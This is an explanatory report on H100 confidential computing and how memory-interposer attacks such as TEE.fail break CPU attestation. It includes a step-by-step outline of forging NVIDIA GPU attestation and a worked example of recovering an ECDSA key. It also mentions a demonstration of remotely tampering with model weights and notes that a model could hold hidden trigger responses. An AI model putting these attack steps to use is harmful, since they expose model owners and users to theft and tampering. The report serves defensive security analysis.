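| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
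| Protection broken | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the interposer does | Records traffic | Redirects addresses | Records traffic |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| What the researchers gained | An SGX attestation key | Access to protected memory | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a CVM on AMD |

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the WireTap interposer consists of second-hand electronics. The attack took under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The researchers used the stolen key to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain with private transactions, and received the secret seed its members share.

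Battering RAM uses an interposer that behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the CPU's checks. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer silently redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. According to the researchers, this allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). On SGX, it let them read and write protected memory freely, as Intel (2025) acknowledges.

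The same Belgian team published an earlier attack, BadRAM, in 2024. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, but KU Leuven says the new attack shows that the underlying hardware is still vulnerable. The new attack needs only limited access to the motherboard, which a data-centre technician has during any routine repair.

TEE.fail extended the recording attack to DDR5, the memory in most servers that host H100s. Previous work had put the cost of a memory interposition setup at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000, with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser. The attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to a press report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. A hostile host already has this control.

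The interposer monitors only one of 16 memory channels, so the researchers needed kernel access to make the CPU place the target data on that channel.

### From ciphertext to an attestation key

The recorded ciphertext does not reveal a whole model or conversation, because an observer can recognise only values they have seen or can predict. Cryptographic keys are more exposed, because the programs that use them handle many predictable values.

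Intel's attestation depends on the provisioning certification key, which Intel certifies for each machine. When the CPU signs with this key, it picks a secret one-time number, k. The signing program prepares a table of values that anyone can calculate, then looks up entries according to the bits of k. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the table's ciphertexts and matched each lookup against it. With a 16-entry table, each match reveals four bits of k, so 64 matches reveal a 256-bit k.

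Knowing k is enough to calculate the private key from a single signature. In ECDSA, the usual signature scheme for this purpose, the signature s depends on the private key d, the hash h of the message, and a public number r:

s = (h + r × d) ÷ k

The attacker rearranges this to find the key:

d = (s × k − h) ÷ r

In this example, every result is a remainder after division by 17. Suppose h is 6, r is 4, the signature value s is 3, and the attacker has learned that k is also 3. Then s × k − h is 3, and the private key is the number that gives 3 when multiplied by 4. That number is 5, because 4 × 5 is 20, which leaves a remainder of 3.

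The researchers extracted the key from a machine that Intel rated fully up to date. They then created their own attestation keys, certified them with the stolen key, and used them to sign TDX and SGX reports containing whatever they liked. The forged reports work from any CPU, even one with no protection.

The researchers also broke confidential computing on AMD's newest CPUs, the Zen 5 generation, recovering signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a CVM. These CPUs have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a CVM's encrypted memory but does not protect against an interposer.

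This second kind of theft doesn't involve forged attestation. The operator of the rented H100 could try it on the customer's own CVM, for example to take the private key that protects the CVM's network connections. The researchers did not report extracting the session keys that the CVM shares with a GPU, so it is unclear how hard that would be.

### What TEE.fail means for NVIDIA's attestation

TEE.fail did not break a GPU. The researchers instead passed NVIDIA's attestation with a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. Their target was dstack, software from Phala Network that runs containers in TDX. Applied to a customer with a confidential model, the deception would go like this:

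1. The attacker extracts an Intel key from one server.
2. The attacker sets up an ordinary machine and forges a TDX report that describes the approved CVM, with the right driver and verifier.
3. The customer sends a nonce.
4. The attacker has a genuine H100 elsewhere sign the nonce in CC-On mode, and forwards its report.
5. The customer checks both reports, finds them valid, and sends the key that decrypts the model.
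6. The attacker runs the model with no protection and reads everything.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on two dstack applications, one that hosts Jupyter notebooks and one that provides a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation even though their workloads ran entirely outside a TEE.

The deception works because NVIDIA's reports are not tied to a specific virtual machine, as *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* points out. Measured software in the CVM is supposed to supply that link, and the forged TDX report falsely indicates that this software is present. The same article says TEE.fail defeats the protections of all three chip makers. That fairly describes the result for the customer but is misleading about the cause, since nobody extracted an NVIDIA key or read a GPU's protected memory.

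Putting a hash of the GPU's report in the CPU's evidence would not help here, because the attacker can write any hash into a forged CPU report. TDISP would have the same problem if the customer learned of the pairing only from the CPU's evidence. A stronger design would let the customer encrypt the model for a key that only the GPU holds. The H100 does not offer this to remote customers because its encrypted session ends at the driver in the CVM.

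Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept only CPUs known to be in secure places. Since the disclosure, some TEE projects have been adding lists of such CPUs or checks that a machine belongs to a known cloud. These measures help against a stranger who runs a server at home, but not against the cloud provider itself.

### Who takes responsibility for memory interposers

NVIDIA wants confidential computing on the H100 to resist interposers on DDR memory, but as Nertney explains, it relies on the CPU vendors to protect that memory. Those vendors make no such promise:

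- AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the attack compromised encrypted data. It says AMD does not plan any mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.
- Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change its position that these attacks are out of scope. It names the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned.

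Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption engine, so existing hardware will remain vulnerable.

NVIDIA's goal therefore holds for PCIe, as far as anyone has shown, but not for DDR memory, because the CPU's memory encryption has no equivalent of the counter-based IV that changes with every message on the PCIe link.

NVIDIA's recent reference design, which excludes physical attacks altogether, is closer to what customers can expect.

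Choosing another CPU from NVIDIA's list does not avoid the problem. Emerald Rapids, the fifth-generation Xeon, is the Intel platform that TEE.fail broke, and Granite Rapids belongs to the Xeon 6 family. Battering RAM attacks DDR4 memory, which Milan uses. The remaining option, AMD's Genoa, is unlikely to be safer because it predates Zen 5 and lacks ciphertext hiding.

For AMD processors, the original white paper required SEV-SNP, but Nertney and Mandakolathur require only SEV and recommend SNP to protect against attacks on memory integrity. The customer's policy should therefore require SNP.

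### Opening the GPU package

Data in the H100's HBM is in plaintext, so an attacker who could probe the memory would not have to break any encryption. Gu and colleagues treat such probing as out of scope because the package has many layers and dense connections, and opening it is likely to destroy the chip. The memory interface is also 5,120 bits wide, which is far too many connections to tap with a few probes. The server version can use up to 700 watts, so the attacker would have to keep the opened GPU cool while it runs.

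No one appears to have published an attack that involves opening an H100's package. The risk of damaging the GPU would deter an operator who owns thousands less than an attacker who has only one. The operator could practise on some GPUs, modify others before any customer's model was loaded, discard those that broke, and rent out one that survived. Attestation might not reveal the modification, because it covers firmware and settings, and NVIDIA has not described any sensor that would report an opened package.

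As an illustration, if one attempt in 20 succeeded and each GPU cost $30,000, a working modified GPU would cost about $600,000 on average, plus the laboratory and staff. Such a high failure rate would deter a hobbyist or a dishonest technician, but might not deter a state that wanted a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

An attacker who wanted a GPU's identity key could tolerate failures even more easily, since the chip would not have to work after the key was extracted. They could also try glitching before opening anything. Even with the key, they would still have to get past the CPU's attestation.

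*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, supports this caution, saying that confidential computing was not built for sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store a model and do all of the model's computation inside. The module would have no general-purpose software and would accept only a few kinds of request. It would require new hardware, so it does not help someone renting an H100 today.

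Some attacks fall between tapping a bus and opening a chip. Gu and colleagues mention earlier work on electromagnetic side channels in NVIDIA GPUs, which an attacker might measure from outside the package. They note that published attacks on GPU hardware usually assume the attacker shares the GPU with the victim. It is unknown how much an antenna could pick up next to an H100 running in confidential computing mode.

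### What NVIDIA's keys can authorise

Even if every physical attack failed, the customer would still have to trust NVIDIA, because it controls the keys that sign firmware, the certificate authority that certifies each GPU, and the manifests that list known-good measurements.

NVIDIA could use its firmware key to sign firmware that copies model weights out of protected memory. The GPU would run it, but the firmware's hash would not match the published manifest, so NVIDIA would also have to sign a manifest for it. NVIDIA could also use its certificate authority to certify a key it held, and a program with that key could imitate an H100 without a GPU. If the customer uses NVIDIA's online verification service, the service could falsely report a pass.

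A thief with these keys could do much the same. NVIDIA could revoke the affected certificates once it learned of the theft, but withdrawing the firmware key would be harder because the chip itself would have to stop accepting it.

A customer who verifies locally, keeps copies of old manifests and accepts only listed versions would notice if NVIDIA offered a different manifest for the same version. Comparing manifests with other customers would expose one made for a single target. Neither precaution helps detect a false certificate or a harmful function that was in the firmware from the start. Most of the firmware is closed, so outsiders could easily miss such a function.

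Customers also have to trust NVIDIA's promise to destroy its copies of the identity keys. The promise suggests that the keys exist outside the chip for a time, and no test on a finished GPU can confirm that every copy is gone. Customers would need to trust NVIDIA less if the chip generated its own key and never released it.

### Manufacturing, shipping and legal orders

Nertney and Mandakolathur say hardware vendors give customers confidence that nobody can meaningfully modify the hardware during its "often global" shipping without detection. This is reasonable for counterfeit GPUs, which certificates can identify; altered firmware, which measurements can reveal; and recording devices on the PCIe link, which encryption prevents from reading the data.

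The claim does not fully hold for changes to the silicon or inside the package. A chip with a hidden circuit could run genuine firmware, report the correct hashes and still leak data. NVIDIA also depends on other companies to make its chips, memory and circuit boards. A customer cannot inspect any of this, and opening a GPU to look would probably ruin it.

A government could also order NVIDIA to sign special firmware or certify a fake device, or order the cloud provider to fit an interposer. There is no public evidence that this has happened to NVIDIA's confidential computing, but a secret order might leave none. Using different vendors for the CPU and GPU gives little protection against such orders, because NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all based in Santa Clara, California, and are subject to the same laws.

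Most companies can reasonably accept this risk because they already trust these vendors with their ordinary computers, but a foreign government that wants to keep a model secret from the United States cannot. Attestation would give that government no assurance against it, because the companies that could receive the order also sign the evidence.

### Management controllers and the Eclypsium demonstration

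A server contains other processors whose firmware does not appear in the GPU's attestation report. The most powerful is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets administrators restart, update and repair the server remotely. NVIDIA's DGX H100 servers rely on BMCs. On its developer blog, NVIDIA calls BMCs "a potential compromise plane" and warns that they often operate outside normal security monitoring, run third-party firmware, and can give an intruder lasting access that is hard to detect.

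Recent disclosures support this warning. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported in August 2026 that the security firm runZero had found more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from makers including Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro. runZero's scans also found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet. The following month, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, a widely used open-source BMC program, that let an attacker bypass the login or gain extra privileges.

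BMC flaws matter for a confidential H100 mainly because they can give an outsider much of a hostile administrator's control over the server. CC mode's threat model already includes such an attacker, and CC mode restricts the BMC's access to the GPU. The attacker also can't attach an interposer through the BMC. But an intruder who went on to control the host might be able to use software attacks such as the one on Milan to break the CPU's attestation remotely.

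On 29 October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated an attack on a server's infrastructure that altered an AI model's weights remotely, in under a minute and without any sign that users would notice. NVIDIA was its partner in the demonstration, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026). The altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan and advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home, according to *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026).

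Eclypsium's report lists management processors, firmware, memory controllers and other devices among the components that control a running model. But Geller (2026) explains in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers. CC mode moves the graphics driver into the CVM and blocks the host from GPU memory, so it should stop an attack through the host. An NVIDIA spokesperson said that strong memory access protections block such attacks.

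The demonstration is therefore a good reason to turn confidential computing on. It should not count as a break of CC mode, because it is unclear whether the GPU was in that mode. It also does not show whether a compromised BMC could change the weights on a confidential H100. That depends on how well the GPU's firmware enforces the restrictions on management access, which outsiders have not been able to examine.

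### Which attackers the protection stops

None of these protections keeps the service running, and NVIDIA excludes denial of service from its threat model. Cutting the power gives an attacker no data directly, but repeated failures could help indirectly. Each restart forces the customer to load the model again, perhaps on a GPU that the operator has prepared, and adds pressure to relax a strict attestation policy.

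The table assumes an H100 in CC mode with one CVM, current firmware and a customer who checks both the CPU and the GPU.

| Attacker | What holds | What fails | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tenant with a separate GPU | Memory isolation; erasure at reset | Nothing shown against an H100 in CC mode | Whether shared hardware leaks timing |
| A user who can run GPU code inside the CVM | Isolation from the physical host | CC mode does not separate users within one CVM | Whether Rowhammer works on the H100's HBM3 |
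| An intruder who controls the host's software or BMC | Encryption of bulk data; GPU firewalls; detection of altered firmware | Timing and some metadata leak; software alone can break attestation on AMD Milan | Flaws in closed firmware and in the CUDA path |
| A technician who also has a cheap memory interposer | Encryption on the PCIe link | CPU memory protection and attestation, and with them the proof that the GPU is attached to the CVM | Whether GPU session keys can leak from the CVM's memory |
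| A well-funded operator with many GPUs | Separate identity keys limit the damage from one theft | Everything a cheap interposer breaks | Resistance to glitching, package probing and extraction of the identity key |
| A supplier who alters the hardware | Detection of counterfeit GPUs and replaced firmware | Attestation cannot reveal a hidden circuit | Whether anyone has altered a GPU in this way |
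| NVIDIA, a thief with its keys, or a government that can compel it | Stored manifests and fixed version lists may expose some changes | Firmware signatures, GPU certificates and online verification | Whether anyone has misused these powers |
| Any host that wants to stop the service | Temporary keys disappear with the power | Availability | How often customers relax their checks to restore service |

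## How AI developers use confidential GPUs

People who use an AI service normally have to trust the company that runs the model and the cloud that hosts it. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for private language-model services, points out that a provider with its own servers can read every prompt. Confidential GPUs can keep prompts hidden from both the provider and the cloud. They can also protect a developer's model from theft by the operator of the machine it runs on.

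### Who is protected from whom

Pattern Labs and Anthropic (2025), in *Confidential Inference Systems*, treat these as separate goals, which a service can pursue alone or together. (Pattern Labs, a security company, is now called Irregular.)

| | Private prompts | Private weights |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the secret | The user | The model's developer |
| Who should not see it | The developer and the cloud operator | The cloud operator and the users |
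| What the owner needs to know about the serving program | It does not store or forward prompts | It does not release the weights |

A service that protects its weights may leave prompts exposed. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the provider decrypts each prompt on arrival and then forwards it to the protected machine. Such a provider could truthfully advertise confidential GPUs and still read every prompt. To prevent this, the user's device has to encrypt the prompt so that only the CVM can decrypt it.

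The serving program handles both secrets in plaintext, so the user and the developer each need to know exactly what it does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that everyone involved be able to read its source code. But whoever compiles the code could secretly add something to it. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file, so each party can build the program and compare its hash with the one in the CPU's evidence.

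### How the CVM gets the key to the weights

Suppose the company renting an H100 keeps its encrypted model in the cloud operator's storage. The CVM needs the decryption key, but the operator must not get it. The following steps combine the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic with the joint CPU and GPU check in Intel's *GPU attestation*:

1. The company encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with another key, which stays in a key service.
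2. The CVM starts and generates a temporary key pair. The private key never leaves its protected memory.
3. The CVM collects the GPU's report and the CPU's evidence, which includes the temporary public key or its hash.
4. The CVM sends the evidence and the encrypted data key to the key service.
5. The key service, or a verifier working for it, compares the evidence with the company's policy, which lists the approved program, driver and firmware versions.
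6. If everything matches, the key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and returns it.
7. The CVM recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU through the bounce buffer.

The host carries these messages but cannot read the data key. Forwarding evidence from a genuine CVM elsewhere would not help the host either, because only that CVM could decrypt the reply. But an attacker who can forge CPU evidence, which TEE.fail showed is possible, could put their own public key in it and receive the data key.

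The key service also has to be out of the attacker's reach. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it.

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's account with the same cloud | Easy to set up | The cloud operator, or a thief with the developer's administrator account, could get around the policy |
| The developer's own machine | The cloud operator cannot change the policy | The developer has to build it, secure it and check the evidence correctly |
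| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | The key is hard to preserve across restarts |

A developer who distrusts the cloud operator should not use the operator's key service. For models that states might try to steal, the research organisation RAND requires the key to stay inside the TEE, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. RAND also requires the TEE to resist physical attacks. Cheap memory interposers have defeated the CPU protection that the H100 depends on, so current servers probably do not meet that requirement.

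If someone finds a flaw in the serving program, the developer has to install a fixed version and remove the old one from the policy's approved list. Otherwise a hostile host could start the old version, let it pass attestation and receive the key, and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to decrypt a model. This would suit the company renting one H100, which rarely needs to load its model.

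### Confidential GPU services and their public checks

| System | CPU protection | GPU | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure NCCadsH100v5 | AMD SEV-SNP | H100 | Customers can request attestation |
| Google Cloud Confidential Space | Depends on the machine | Hopper | Customers can use Intel as the verifier |
| Google Cloud Confidential G4 | AMD SEV | RTX PRO 6000 | Customers can request CPU and GPU attestation |
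| Meta's Private Processing | AMD SEV-SNP | H100 | Users' devices check a third-party ledger; two security firms have published reviews |
| Anthropic's research design | A separate virtual machine, with boot measurements | Not specified | The design is public, but it is not a product |

Microsoft offered H100 confidential virtual machines to selected Azure customers in November 2023 (*Preview*, 2023). They have since become generally available, according to NVIDIA's *Now in General Availability*. Microsoft's *GPU options* specifies fourth-generation AMD EPYC processors for these machines. Customers can run software in the protected machines, but they still have to choose a serving program and set up key release.

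Google Cloud's Confidential Space is for organisations that want to combine data without showing it to each other or to Google. In June, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that Confidential Space's support for Hopper GPUs was generally available. Customers can have Intel Trust Authority check a Confidential Space environment before they release keys, so they do not have to rely on Google's verification.

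The G4 machines were still in preview then. Lugani and Narjala describe the machines' CPU protection only as "AMD SEV", which could mean the original version or the stronger SEV-SNP, so a customer would need to check which one applies. In the same announcement, they say that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices, is expanding to Google Cloud with Intel TDX and Blackwell GPUs.

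Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users have AI summarise their messages without Meta reading them. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that a user's device compares the CVM's measurements with a ledger run by a third party before it sends any messages. The ledger makes it harder for Meta to give one user a different program from everyone else. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that the system uses H100s and that Meta's white paper acknowledges their HBM is unencrypted.

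NCC Group (2025), a security firm, reviewed the design, GPU settings and logging of Meta's system. It also reviewed the proofs that let outsiders check which software images and built-in prompts Meta uses. In a separate review, Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of which might have let an attacker bypass the privacy guarantees (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Like other users of attested TLS, Meta has also had to deal with relay and diversion attacks.

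Anthropic's work is at an earlier stage. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which accompanied the June 2025 paper with Pattern Labs, describes the work as a sketch of research and does not commit to a product. In this design, most of the serving software runs outside the trusted area, where engineers can change it often. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts the weights and prompts and passes them to the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip). The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, and the signature shows that several engineers have reviewed the code.

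This design does not require GPUs with a confidential computing mode, because not all accelerators have one, so Anthropic would still rely on its cloud providers to secure the data centres and the hypervisor. Anthropic would also run the key server that determines which machines to trust, though it is exploring ways for other parties to run their own. Without independent key servers, users would have to trust Anthropic to set the rules for decrypting their data.

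### Proving where a chip is

Some policymakers want to use the keys inside AI chips to enforce export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but smugglers may have moved more than 450,000 there in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

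H100 attestation proves a chip's identity but not its location. A verifier could estimate the chip's distance by timing its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds can be at most 200 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so the method can confirm that a chip is nearby but cannot prove that it is far away.

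The chip must also sign the reply, or the smuggler could have another computer in Singapore answer for it. Signing takes time, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the chip's possible distance. If an H100 took 50 milliseconds to sign a report, the verifier could tell only that it was within about 5,000 kilometres, which includes Shenzhen. The verifier could subtract the signing time if it knew the shortest time the chip could take. A smuggler who extracted the chip's key could still defeat the test by signing on a faster computer in Singapore.

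*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy research institute IAPS, concludes that a timing system could verify location with software alone and would be fairly cheap. CSET compared timing with inspections, GPS and other methods. Only timing and physical inspections met its standards for accuracy, security, repeatability and independent checking. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing, though Feldgoise says timing also has serious limitations.

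NVIDIA already has software that can estimate a GPU's location. NVIDIA announced it as an optional tool for monitoring the health of large groups of GPUs and made it generally available as Fleet Intelligence in May 2026. It works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that it estimates location from the signal delay to NVIDIA's servers, about as accurately as an IP address would.

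Fleet Intelligence is a weak defence against smuggling because the server's owner chooses whether to install it. Its cryptographic GPU check also supports only Blackwell and Vera Rubin so far, according to daily.dev's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*. An H100 has the keys for such a check, but the service does not seem to use them yet.

### The Chip Security Act

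A US law may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. Bill Huizenga's office reports in *UNANIMOUS* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. The committee's March 2026 version would give the government up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text, which allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures. These could include timing checks or periodic inspections. Rehman objects that the inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

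The annual defence bill published on 8 December 2026 includes chip-tracking requirements (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) names the Chip Security Act as one source of the bill's language. The House had not yet voted on the bill at that point.

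The industry disagrees about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, though they never put this in writing. NVIDIA's existing software makes his account plausible, at least for rough location estimates.

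Location checks can help regulators find smuggled chips, but even a correct location does not reveal who is using a chip over the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

### Proving what a chip computed

Regulators might also want proof that a company used an approved model, or that it did not secretly train a prohibited one. Zero-knowledge proofs can prove that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model. But they slow the model by several orders of magnitude, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, which considers TEEs as an alternative.

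The H100's attestation report does not cover the model, so measured software in the confidential VM (CVM) would have to prove which model produced an answer. It could do this by signing a statement that links the model's hash to each answer.

| Claim | Whether an H100 can support it today | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This is a genuine GPU with approved firmware | Yes | Current revocation data |
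| This GPU is within a certain distance | Partly | Timing servers and a fast, predictable signed reply |
| This model produced this answer | Partly | Measured software in the CVM that records both |
| This GPU did only a certain amount of work this year | No | A tamper-resistant record that survives resets and cannot be turned off |
| Nobody used this GPU in a prohibited training run | No | The same record, with details of the work and of any linked GPUs |

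The last two claims are much harder to verify because the regulator needs to know about everything the GPU did, including work outside CC mode. A company could run an approved model while inspectors were watching, then reset the GPU to CC-Off and train something else. NVIDIA would probably have to add new measurements to its firmware, and might also need new hardware to stop the owner from erasing them.

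A cloud customer can withhold its data if attestation fails, but a regulator has to check a machine whose owner may want to deceive it and can spend months attacking the hardware in private. If the regulator's evidence depends on software in the confidential virtual machine (CVM), the owner could forge it with the same memory interposers that threaten cloud customers. The evidence would be most useful alongside inspections and sales records, and least reliable against a government that had decided to cheat.

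### Leaks through answers and software flaws

Even if the hardware works perfectly, a model's answers reveal something about it. A competitor can send many prompts and train another model to imitate the answers. Confidential computing does not prevent this, because the competitor uses the service in the normal way. The developer can limit the number of requests and look for suspicious patterns, but such patterns are harder to find if it cannot read the prompts.

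Anthropic suggests slowing the copying of a model's exact weights by limiting how much data can leave the server. Suppose a model has 140 gigabytes of weights and produces 1,000 tokens, or about 4 kilobytes of text, per second. If the server could send data only at that rate, an attacker who had broken into it would need about 405 days to send out all the weights. The limit would have to be outside the attacker's control, and it would not stop anyone from imitating the model.

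A flaw in the serving software is especially dangerous because that software runs inside the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in the code that reads incoming data could let an attacker run programs in the protected area or read its memory. Other possible weak points include the Linux kernel and libraries for running AI models, such as PyTorch. Attestation would still pass because the flawed program is the one the developer approved.

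A program can also be unsafe because of data that its measurement leaves out. Trail of Bits' first lesson from its review of Private Processing was never to trust such data. For example, if a program reads its settings from an unmeasured file, a hostile host could edit the file to turn on logging. The program's hash would stay the same, so users' devices would keep sending it private messages.

Attestation does not show that a model behaves well. NVIDIA describes attestation as confirming that systems are "operating as intended", but for a GPU this means genuine hardware with authentic firmware. A hash can prove that the server loaded a particular model, but it cannot show whether that model gives accurate medical advice, follows its developer's rules or contains a hidden response to a secret phrase. Testers have to check for these things separately, and attestation can then confirm that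 the server is using the model they tested.

### Whether confidentiality hides misuse

AI companies often scan prompts for signs of misuse, such as attempts to develop weapons or break into computers. If a service hides prompts from its operator, the operator cannot read them to check for misuse, and a court cannot make it hand them over. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* presents this as a benefit for users, but it would also benefit criminals. The author estimates a chance of about 70 percent that both OpenAI and Anthropic will offer such services by mid-2027.

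Developers could move the scanning inside the protected area. Anthropic suggests that the trusted loader could refuse to run a model without a signature from a safety classifier, a program that checks whether a request is acceptable. Meta may already do something similar, since NCC Group's review of Private Processing covered an "Output Guard" model. The classifier could block dangerous requests without anyone reading them, and attestation could prove to users that the classifier did not copy their prompts elsewhere.

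This would not fully replace ordinary monitoring. Staff could not read a blocked conversation to check whether the classifier had made a mistake. They would also struggle to spot someone who split a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests, perhaps across several accounts. The protected software could keep encrypted records or report serious cases, but each exception would weaken the promise of privacy, and users would need to know about it in advance.

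The objection is stronger when a customer rents a confidential GPU and chooses all the software, because they can leave out the classifier. The cloud operator still knows who is paying and roughly how much computing they use. It could also ask for attestation itself and accept only customers who run an approved serving program. That would let it enforce a safety rule without seeing any prompts, but it would prevent customers from running their own programs, which is one of the main reasons to rent a GPU. It also wouldn't stop someone from running a downloaded model on their own hardware.
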